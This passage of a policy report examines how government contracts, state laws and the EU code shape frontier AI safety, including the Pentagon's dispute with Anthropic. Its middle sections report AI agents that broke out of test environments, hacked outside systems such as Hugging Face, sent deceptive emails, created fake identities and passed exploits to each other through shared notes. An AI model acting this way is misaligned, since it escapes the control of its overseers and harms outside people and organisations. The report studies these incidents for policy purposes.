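The surviving designation is narrower, since it covers only contractors' work on the Pentagon's systems. But a contractor that has to keep Claude out of its military work may find it simpler to use another model for everything. In October, lawyers at Blank Rome said one step contractors could take was to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

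### Did the dispute weaken Anthropic's safety framework?

Anthropic published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Axios covered both events in an article on how competition loosens guardrails, but the shared date is not enough to conclude that one caused the other.

The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic rewrote its policy to please the Pentagon. Anthropic had been preparing the rewrite for about a year, and it couldn't have drafted a policy of that length in response to an ultimatum it received the same day. In Lin's account of the negotiations, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to change only its usage restrictions, while the rewrite dealt with other commitments, chiefly when the company would hold back a dangerous model. It would have been odd for Anthropic to try to please the Pentagon with a concession nobody there had requested, then refuse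 the Pentagon's only request two days later.

The dispute could still have affected the timing, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The talks had been going on since autumn, and a company preparing for a costly fight may want to settle other matters first. Competition is a more plausible common cause, since it gave Anthropic a reason to make its strongest safeguards depend on what rivals do and gave the Pentagon other suppliers to turn to.

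### What did refusing cost, and what did it bring in?

The July 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value. Most of the threatened loss therefore came from customers the government might scare away, rather than from the business it withdrew itself.

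More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

The actual loss is much harder to establish. Defense News reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions, but the company was asking judges for help and had reason to choose a high figure. Lin blocked most of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says the administration was reportedly complying in April and letting employees and contractors keep using Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, but the government's lawyers argued before Lin that the company's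 federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

The same lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the blacklisting. Lin replied that the rise happened while her order was protecting the company, so it couldn't show what the full measures would have done. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, describing Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

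Within days of the refusal, Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, Axios reported. Customers could see and reward the refusal, unlike most safety measures, because it took no expertise to understand and the president publicised it. But download rankings are a poor guide to income. Many of the new users may have paid nothing or soon left, and they would have to bring in a great deal of revenue to make up for billions in lost business sales.

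Anthropic's best protection was probably the quality of its models. In April it announced Mythos, a model it was offering to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun to use it. A developer with a less capable model could have taken the same stand without having anything the government wanted.

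## Which buyers ask AI developers for more safety, and does it work?

While the Pentagon was pressing for fewer limits on AI models, many other large buyers were asking developers for better privacy, security and reliability, mostly to protect themselves. A developer can provide all three without making it harder for a stranger to design a pathogen with the same model, or for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) to escape its developer's control.

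### What do states and European governments ask for?

In March 2026, California tried to raise standards through its own purchasing. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26 gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications that AI companies might have to provide when bidding for state contracts, attesting to their policies and explaining them. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest". It covers bidders from anywhere in the country but doesn't reopen existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026).

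The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) said companies would have to show policies "that prevent misuse of their technology", which could have included misuse for biological weapons. But in September, Newsom said in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that the March order aimed to "protect civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". A developer could meet a high standard on all three and still sell a model that helps people make weapons.

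California is dealing with the larger dangers through law. The September order followed reports that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and that people had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI. Newsom asked a state agency to study whether developers should have independent inspectors in their labs, build a "kill switch" into their models and be required to report losses of control. In November the agency recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

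A law makes sense here because a developer can escape a contract term by giving up the contract. But California could later combine legal requirements with contract terms. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two new laws that provide for independent bodies to assess AI models and for a state register of AI auditors. The responsible state agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for the assessors. The state could then buy only models that an approved assessor has examined.

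According to Bloomberg Government's commentary *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, AI companies can't afford to lose California's business. They would probably do a few weeks of paperwork to keep it, since even a small contract would justify that, but it's much less clear that they would delay a model for the same contract. The commentary is more convincing about another part of the March order, which lets California's chief information security officer bypass federal supply chain designations like the one against Anthropic. If a state keeps buying from a developer that the Pentagon has punished for its usage restrictions, the developer loses less revenue by keeping those restrictions.

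European public buyers also mostly ask about the system they are buying. In March 2025 a network of public buyers run by the European Commission published updated, optional model clauses for AI contracts. The version for high-risk systems follows the EU's AI Act and covers risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It suits an application, such as a system that sorts benefit claims, much better than it suits the general-purpose model the application is built on. Britain's Procurement Policy Note 017, issued in February 2025, is narrower and mainly helps public bodies find out whether bidders used AI to write their bids or plan to use it in the work.

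Britain's main work on catastrophic risk takes place in its AI Security Institute, which tests models but doesn't buy them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in one month of cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters, so the test conditions differed from those a customer would encounter. Still, a British department could get such results from its own government if it wanted to make its purchases depend on them.

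### What do banks, hospitals, cloud platforms and insurers ask for?

Banks have the most detailed requirements, largely because regulators impose them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract with a technology supplier must state, among other things, where the supplier processes data, how it will help after an incident and when the bank may end the contract. If the service supports an important function, the bank also needs rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. These terms address security and reliability. Because every EU bank has to ask for them, a supplier can't avoid them by selling to a less demanding bank.

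American hospitals ask first for data protection. Under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, a company that handles patient records for a hospital must sign an agreement that limits what it does with them and requires it to report breaches. An AI developer can meet this requirement by storing less data or isolating it, without changing how the model answers questions about viruses.

Cloud platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure resell models to other businesses, so a condition they set could reach thousands of customers. In practice, they pass on the developers' usage policies and add some filters. But their customers' demand for privacy can make misuse harder to prevent. Amazon, for example, has promised Bedrock customers that the companies whose models it sells can't see their prompts. This protects customers' secrets but makes it harder for the developer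 to spot someone working towards a weapon, so the platform has to monitor for misuse instead.

Insurers could charge careful developers less, as they charge less to insure a building with sprinklers, but some have instead limited their coverage of AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. An exclusion doesn't require developers to do anything, but it gives businesses that lose coverage a reason to ask more questions before they buy an AI product.

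Other insurers sell cover for AI failures and set conditions for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has linked its insurance to a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Most of the standard concerns the customer's own risks, such as leaked data and unreliable answers, but unlike most private requirements, it also addresses misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. However, it applies mainly to companies that build products on top of models, not to how frontier developers train them.

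Policy limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent catastrophes. In the earlier example, a $20 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save $100,000 on average if the developer installed the safeguard, so it could offer only a tiny discount for doing so.

### Did Washington use its contracts after the agent incidents?

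In May 2026 the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A developer whose model failed could have lost the whole public sector as a customer.

President Trump's order of 2 June was much milder. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), developers may choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and doesn't make developers' federal contracts depend on taking part. An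 earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House called off a signing ceremony for that draft hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

Then a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's security researchers later traced this to early May, when agents struggling with their assigned security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Nolan reports that the notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models days after OpenAI did, and Meta followed in the first week of August.

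On 4 August White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The government didn't publish the framework, a decision Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

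Reports differ on what the review covers. SiliconANGLE reports that it covers only models with the most advanced hacking abilities. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials told developers that they would also check whether new models could help make biological weapons or break into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons. In both accounts, the government was asking about catastrophic misuse, which most buyers don't ask about. But the review exempts open models, which users can download and modify. One executive told the Inquirer that this made no sense because those models can be just as dangerous.

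No published document tied federal contracts to this review. Companies apparently had their contracts in mind, though. The summary of Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) describes them pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". Critics also doubt that a developer could safely decline. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. PYMNTS reports that before the framework existed, the administration had used export controls to block the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models and had pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The government therefore had strong ways to pressure developers without threatening their contracts.

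A memorandum of 6 June lets the US government end contracts with technology suppliers that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with" administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Officials could use this power against a careless developer or one that insists on more limits than they want. The memorandum also bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens, which partly overlaps with one of the bans Anthropic had fought to keep.

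The Pentagon's 2025 contracts contain one term about future dangers. According to the documents Biddle obtained, it required developers to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of how their own future models might cause harm. The Pentagon wanted to "avoid strategic surprise", but the term didn't require developers to make their models any safer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted the claim that developers are especially good at such forecasts.

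Civilian agencies may get their own standard contract term on AI. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has drafted an AI clause on data rights and safeguards but did not list it for its June 2026 contract update. SamSearch's *OSTP Advances AI Procurement Standards for National Security Agencies* (2026) reported plans for White House purchasing standards for national security agencies by October, but did not indicate that they would cover catastrophic risk.

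### Could AI have its own version of FedRAMP?

The best reason for optimism comes from cloud computing. In 2011 the US government set up FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies put their data on them. A provider usually pays an accredited outside assessor to test its service against a government list of security controls, with more than 300 at the middle of three levels. Government officials review the results, and the provider must keep reporting afterwards. Once a service passes, other agencies can reuse most of the work.

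FedRAMP shows that a buyer can turn a vague demand for security into a test that suppliers pass or fail. States created a similar programme, StateRAMP (now GovRAMP), so that one assessment could satisfy many public buyers. Private customers got some of the benefit too, because Google meets the federal standard mostly on its ordinary cloud. But Amazon and Microsoft built separate government clouds for their most sensitive public customers, so the extra protections in those clouds don't automatically reach anyone else.

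GAO reported in 2019 that 15 of 24 large agencies didn't always use services authorised under the programme, although the rules required it. Another weakness is that the provider chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Government review and the accreditation of assessors reduce that problem but don't remove it.

By 2025 federal agencies could already use Claude through Amazon and Google cloud services that FedRAMP had authorised at its highest level. The authorisation covers the system around the model, including who can log in, how the provider encrypts data and how quickly it fixes flaws. It helps protect the copy of the model's weights on that cloud, but not the copies on the developer's own research computers. A service would still qualify if its model had no filters to block help with biological weapons.

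Part of the approach could still work for loss of control, because some of the incidents of 2026 had mundane causes. Meta's model got onto the internet after Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured a test environment. Irregular attributed Anthropic's incidents to the same type of mistake. An assessor can check whether a test environment has a working barrier to the internet, whether anyone reads the logs and how fast staff can shut an agent down. Checking a list of these ordinary security controls could have caught some of the failures.

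No such list can yet establish that a model won't try to escape or that its filters will stop a determined expert. FedRAMP's assessors rely on decades of experience with computer security, whereas METR has found even Anthropic's long risk reports inadequate for ruling out misalignment. An AI version of FedRAMP could certify containment and the protection of model weights fairly soon. If it also certified that a model was "safe", buyers would probably trust the certificate more than the evidence justified.

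A purchasing test would also fall between the two leading developers' proposals. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed strengthening the federal testing centre, then called CAISI. The evaluator couldn't block a release under that plan, but Anthropic proposed days later that the government should be able to block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A test like FedRAMP's would block sales to one group of customers and leave the developer free to sell to everyone else.

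### Does AI meet the conditions for an upward ratchet?

The six conditions for a large buyer to set off a lasting rise in standards look quite different for the two kinds of safety.

| Condition | Data protection, security and reliability | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer wants the higher standard | Met | Partly met |
| It is large enough | Met, by businesses together | Unmet |
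| It can verify what it gets | Partly met | Partly met, by governments only |
| It will punish a supplier that falls short | Partly met | Unmet |
| The supplier can't easily serve it separately | Partly met | Partly met |
| Meeting the requirement leads to investments that are costly to undo | Met | Partly met |

Buyers want reliable and secure models. For agents, this demand overlaps with public safety, since no company wants an agent that deletes its files or follows instructions in a malicious email. The America First Policy Institute reports that the government's testing centre has found that worries about agent security are holding back adoption in federal agencies, and that many companies are delaying too. This gives developers a strong commercial reason to make agents controllable. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, and the victims were outsiders. A developer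 can sell customers a controllable agent and still fail to contain its unreleased models.

The clearest obstacle to using government contracts to raise safety standards is that they are too small. In February 2026 Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion, so its Pentagon contract, worth at most about $100 million a year, was at most about 0.7% of that. In the worked example, the buyer had to account for more than 25% of sales to change the developer's choice, unless the safeguard was cheap. Business customers together are above that share. They brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, by the company's account, and about 40% of OpenAI's by early 2026. A rule can make many such customers demand the same thing, as it has with EU banks, but no comparable rule makes them demand protection against catastrophic misuse.

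Verification is improving for governments but hardly at all for anyone else. Federal reviewers can examine a model before release, which most customers can't. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* says it's unclear what business customers will learn from the tests, and warns resellers not to treat participation as "a government seal of approval". Some may do so anyway. Nolan reports that companies working with open models fear customers will switch to "government-approved" closed ones. If that happened, developers would gain customers for taking part in the review rather than for being safe.

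The reviewers may also not be impartial. The federal testing centre, now renamed CAISSI, is meant to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration that has praised a developer, or quarrelled with it, might want a particular test result.

A bank can punish a developer for a data breach by ending its contract, and agencies that put off buying AI agents are already withholding money. However, customers who have built their work around one model may find it hard to leave. On catastrophic risk, the most prominent case of an American buyer punishing a frontier developer remains the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which penalised the company for keeping limits. The September White House accord includes outside audits but "creates no new regulatory requirements", according to *Trump,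 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The government could give the accord some force by requiring the audits in its own contracts and dropping developers that skipped them.

Whether a developer can serve one buyer separately depends on the safeguard. Anthropic made separate models for national security customers, and a cloud provider can reserve its most secure service for the government. But if federal testers reviewing a model before release find that it can hack into power stations, and the developer retrains it, every customer gets the safer model unless the developer thinks a second version is worth maintaining.

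The last condition favours ordinary security. A developer that has hired a security team, rebuilt its access controls and trained staff to handle audits has little reason to undo that work when a contract ends, and other customers would object if it did. Better containment of test environments should also last, because it spares the developer embarrassing break-ins. Filters against biological weapons are different, because loosening them saves the developer money. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept theirs because of their own policies, without a large customer insisting.

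## Can one strict jurisdiction raise AI safety standards elsewhere?

A law is harder for a developer to escape than a contract term, because avoiding the law means giving up the whole market where it applies. If the developer stays and follows the strict rule everywhere, one government can raise standards in places where it has no authority.

### From California's cars to Germany's

California has long set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how those limits spread and called the process the California effect. According to *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009), carmakers couldn't give up sales in California. Building one kind of car also costs less than building two, so they often sold cleaner cars elsewhere too.

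The limits reached Europe differently, with help from German carmakers. About half of Germany's car exports to the United States went to California, so by the 1980s German carmakers had already adapted to strict standards. They then joined Germany's environmental movement in lobbying for similar limits at home and across the European Community, because they didn't want to compete with imports whose makers had avoided the expense of adapting.

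Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described a similar process for the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, and called it the Brussels effect. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide of their own accord, or foreign governments may copy the rules into their own law, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for it. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions:

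- The market is so large and rich that companies can't afford to leave it.
- The government has institutions able to write and enforce rules.
- It chooses to make those rules strict.
- The rules concern people who can't move. Investors can send their money to a country with lighter rules, but a company that wants European consumers has to follow European ones.
- Production has low divisibility, so companies keep to one standard everywhere.

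Bradford considers the last condition the most important for explaining why some rules spread and others don't. A second version is sometimes technically difficult, too expensive, or legally impossible. A global merger, for example, can't go ahead in only some countries. A company may also fear for its reputation if it openly gives some customers less protection than others.

*Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) measured how much of a policy's effect crosses a border. From 2009, Japan paid people roughly $700 to $1,500 towards a new car if the model met a fuel economy target. The paper compared Japanese companies' American models that were also sold in Japan with those that were not. The subsidy improved fuel economy by 25.2% in Japan and by 8.65% in the American versions of the affected models, about a third as much. The carmakers shared costs mainly when they built both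 versions in the same place. Because Americans drive much further, most of the reduction in carbon dioxide still took place in the United States.

### Do rules about working methods spread too?

Vogel thought rules about a product would spread more easily than rules about how a company makes it. An inspector can test a car's exhaust at the border, but can't tell from a shirt whether the workers who made it were free to join a union. Most AI safety rules deal with how a developer tests, protects and manages its models, so labour rules may be a better comparison than exhaust rules.

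Greenhill and colleagues tested whether labour rights pass from importing to exporting countries, using data on 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. They scored each country on workers' rights to organise, bargain and strike, with one score for its laws and another for what happened in practice. They then averaged the scores of each exporter's customers, giving more weight to the countries that bought more.

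When the customers' average score for laws was one point higher, the exporter's score was about 0.3 points higher three years later, on a scale that runs to 28.5. For practices, the difference was only 0.13 points, and the link was not statistically significant one or two years later. A government can apparently satisfy foreign customers by passing a law, even if it enforces the law weakly.

Even the stronger result is open to doubt. It relies heavily on differences between countries, and after allowing for each country's fixed characteristics, the only significant links reported come from analyses that leave out income and population. Average labour standards in these countries also fell slightly over the period, so trade with strict countries may only have slowed a decline. The process can also work in reverse, since a country that sells mainly to places with weak labour rights has less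 reason to strengthen its own.

The California effect also seems fairly narrow. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with strict emission limits tend to have stricter limits. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking*, examined industry's total spending on reducing pollution in American states between 1977 and 1994, and found that California's influence on other states was minor at best. Strict rules for a particular product may therefore spread without making other governments stricter in general.

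### Why would a leading firm want a stricter law?

The German carmakers wanted strict limits because they had already paid to meet them. Suppose a safeguard costs 30 to develop and 5 a year to run, and developer A has it but developer B doesn't. If a law then requires the safeguard, B must spend 35 in the first year, while A spends nothing extra. A loses only the option of dropping the safeguard later to save 5 a year, and that may matter less to A than ending B's cost advantage.

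Anthropic was in a somewhat similar position when it endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in September 2025. It already published a safety framework and reports on its models, and it argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on both. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would make the same argument, but most of Anthropic's large rivals already had frameworks too, so it can't have expected much of an advantage.

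The prospect of a law can also discourage a company from doing more than it has to. Suppose A hasn't built the safeguard yet and isn't sure it will be worth keeping. A disappointing experiment costs 35 if A can drop the safeguard after a year, but 80 if regulators see that it is feasible and make it compulsory for ten years. A might therefore decide not to try, or not to tell anyone that it had succeeded. The deterrent is weaker if the law also covers A's rivals, and stronger if they can comply more cheaply or operate outside the jurisdiction.

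Voluntary AI safety measures have already become compulsory at least once. Developers began publishing frameworks in 2023, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have since passed laws based on frameworks, transparency and incident reports. Pauses could become compulsory too. At about the time Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Fear of such a law evidently didn't stop Anthropic from announcing the delay, and its chief executive was himself asking for a speed limit. A company that can slow down only if its rivals do has good reason to want its own restraint required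 by law.

### What do the AI laws require?

California first tried a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 in September 2025. By then, legislators had dropped independent audits from SB 53 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

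Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not punish employees who report dangers.

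New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes similar duties in the New York and California laws to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report incidents. The two laws became similar partly because New York weakened its bill. The version its legislature passed in June would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Gluck (2026) describes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* how amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. California's example may have helped New York to pass a law at all, but it also gave the governor a milder law to copy.

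The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter must write a framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. They must also review the framework every year and send the AI Office any update within five business days, explaining how and why the framework changed, as Zhu notes.

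Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish or submit a framework | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
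| Who sees it | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

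At its February 2026 revenue rate of $14 billion a year, Anthropic would earn enough in about 40 minutes to pay the largest fine under SB 53 for one violation. The EU's maximum fine would be about $420 million, or 11 days of revenue.

### How does enforcement stand?

Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a frontier developer under these rules yet. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described California as still at the beginning of implementation, with choices to make about which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

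California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The attorney general currently knows less about a developer's models than METR does. Newsom signed a bill on independent audits in 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026), and it may eventually help.

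SB 53 also did not cover the first serious incident after it took effect, in which OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards this gap as a mistake. The law generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and it defines a catastrophe as serious harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A model can do something very alarming without coming near either threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their break-ins anyway.

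### Do these laws raise standards or set a floor?

So far, California's SB 53 and the EU code mostly set a minimum standard close to what the more careful developers were already doing. Twelve developers had published frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and the law doesn't set a required level of safety or a capability threshold for models. The EU code goes further by making a model's release depend on a judgement about risk, but it leaves that judgement to the developer.

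A legal minimum is still useful. A large developer that released a frontier model in California today without a report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would be breaking the law. Developers also can't withdraw their frameworks when competition gets harder. Unlike voluntary pledges, the laws can keep developers publishing frameworks after the original pressure to do so has gone.

Anyone in the world can also read what a developer publishes to comply with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU's rules instead require disclosure to regulators. A customer in Brazil therefore learns more from California's law, though the EU's may do more to change the model. If the AI Office persuades a developer to retrain a dangerous model, users everywhere probably get the safer one, much as American drivers got more efficient cars from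 factories that also supplied Japan. But a developer can more easily limit a filter or usage restriction to Europe, or delay a model's release there.

These laws most clearly fall short on strictness, one of Bradford's five conditions. Companies can't easily give up the California or EU market, and a second version of a model is expensive to train and test, so a demanding rule could spread widely. But legislators have mostly chosen rules that developers could meet without changing their models, and other states are copying that choice. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) treats the convergence of the two states' laws as more important than their differences, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts too.

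### Can a duty to keep promises make the promises vaguer?

Suppose two developers each find that a model has doubled the speed of their research, and neither pauses. One had promised in its framework to pause at that point, while the other had written only that it "may consider" pausing. Under SB 53, only the first has broken the law. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove numerical thresholds and firm commitments from its framework.

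SB 53 can't have started this trend, since xAI dropped its thresholds and Google DeepMind dropped a numerical example before the law took effect. The fines are small, so developers probably don't fear the penalty itself, though they may fear the publicity and lawsuits that could follow. The law has not obviously made them more open. Among the revisions Zhu examined, developers failed to identify 60% of material changes before 2026 and 67% afterwards, but this compares only three revisions with five.

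A developer can also divide its promises between documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework in which it promises, in nearly the same words as the law, to explain material changes within 30 days. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document, but its account of the rewrite didn't connect the two. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document, so outsiders can't check its list of changes against the old texts.

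Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. That would make weakened commitments easier to spot, but developers could still weaken them openly. To stop commitments from becoming vaguer, a legislature would have to set some of the content itself, such as a minimum list of dangers to test for and a measurable threshold for each. It would then risk writing a poor test into law, which is why California left these choices to developers.

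### Could Congress override the states?

The Trump administration has opposed state laws on frontier AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Members of Congress have since tried to override state laws while creating new federal duties.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*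 (2026). A Senate draft in September would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

On paper, both drafts ask more of frontier developers than SB 53 does. The first would bring back the audits that California's legislators removed, and the second would create a power that no state has. Replacing the state laws could therefore raise standards in the short run. But if the federal rules proved weak, or an administration didn't want to enforce them, no state could enforce rules of its own. States have also reacted faster than Congress. Within months of the break-ins by AI agents, California had new laws on audits and an official recommendation to give the state emergency powers over dangerous models.

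Congress generally barred states from setting their own exhaust limits for new cars, but it let California apply for permission to be stricter, and from 1977 it let other states adopt California's limits. Manufacturers faced at most two standards instead of fifty, and the stricter one could still spread. A federal AI law could do the same by setting a national minimum and letting one or more states exceed it.

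## Do joint safety pledges hold when a member can gain by breaking them?

A legal speed limit on AI development would bind every developer at once, but no legislature has passed one. Until one does, developers can only make joint pledges, and each could gain by breaking its pledge while the others keep theirs. Two older industries each made joint pledges after a disaster, with very different results.

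### Chemicals and nuclear power

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, but the whole chemical industry lost the public's trust. In the late 1980s the American manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. But members graded their own progress, and the association didn't publish the grades or expel anyone for falling short.

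King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the US government's register of toxic releases to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and industry. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to be members.

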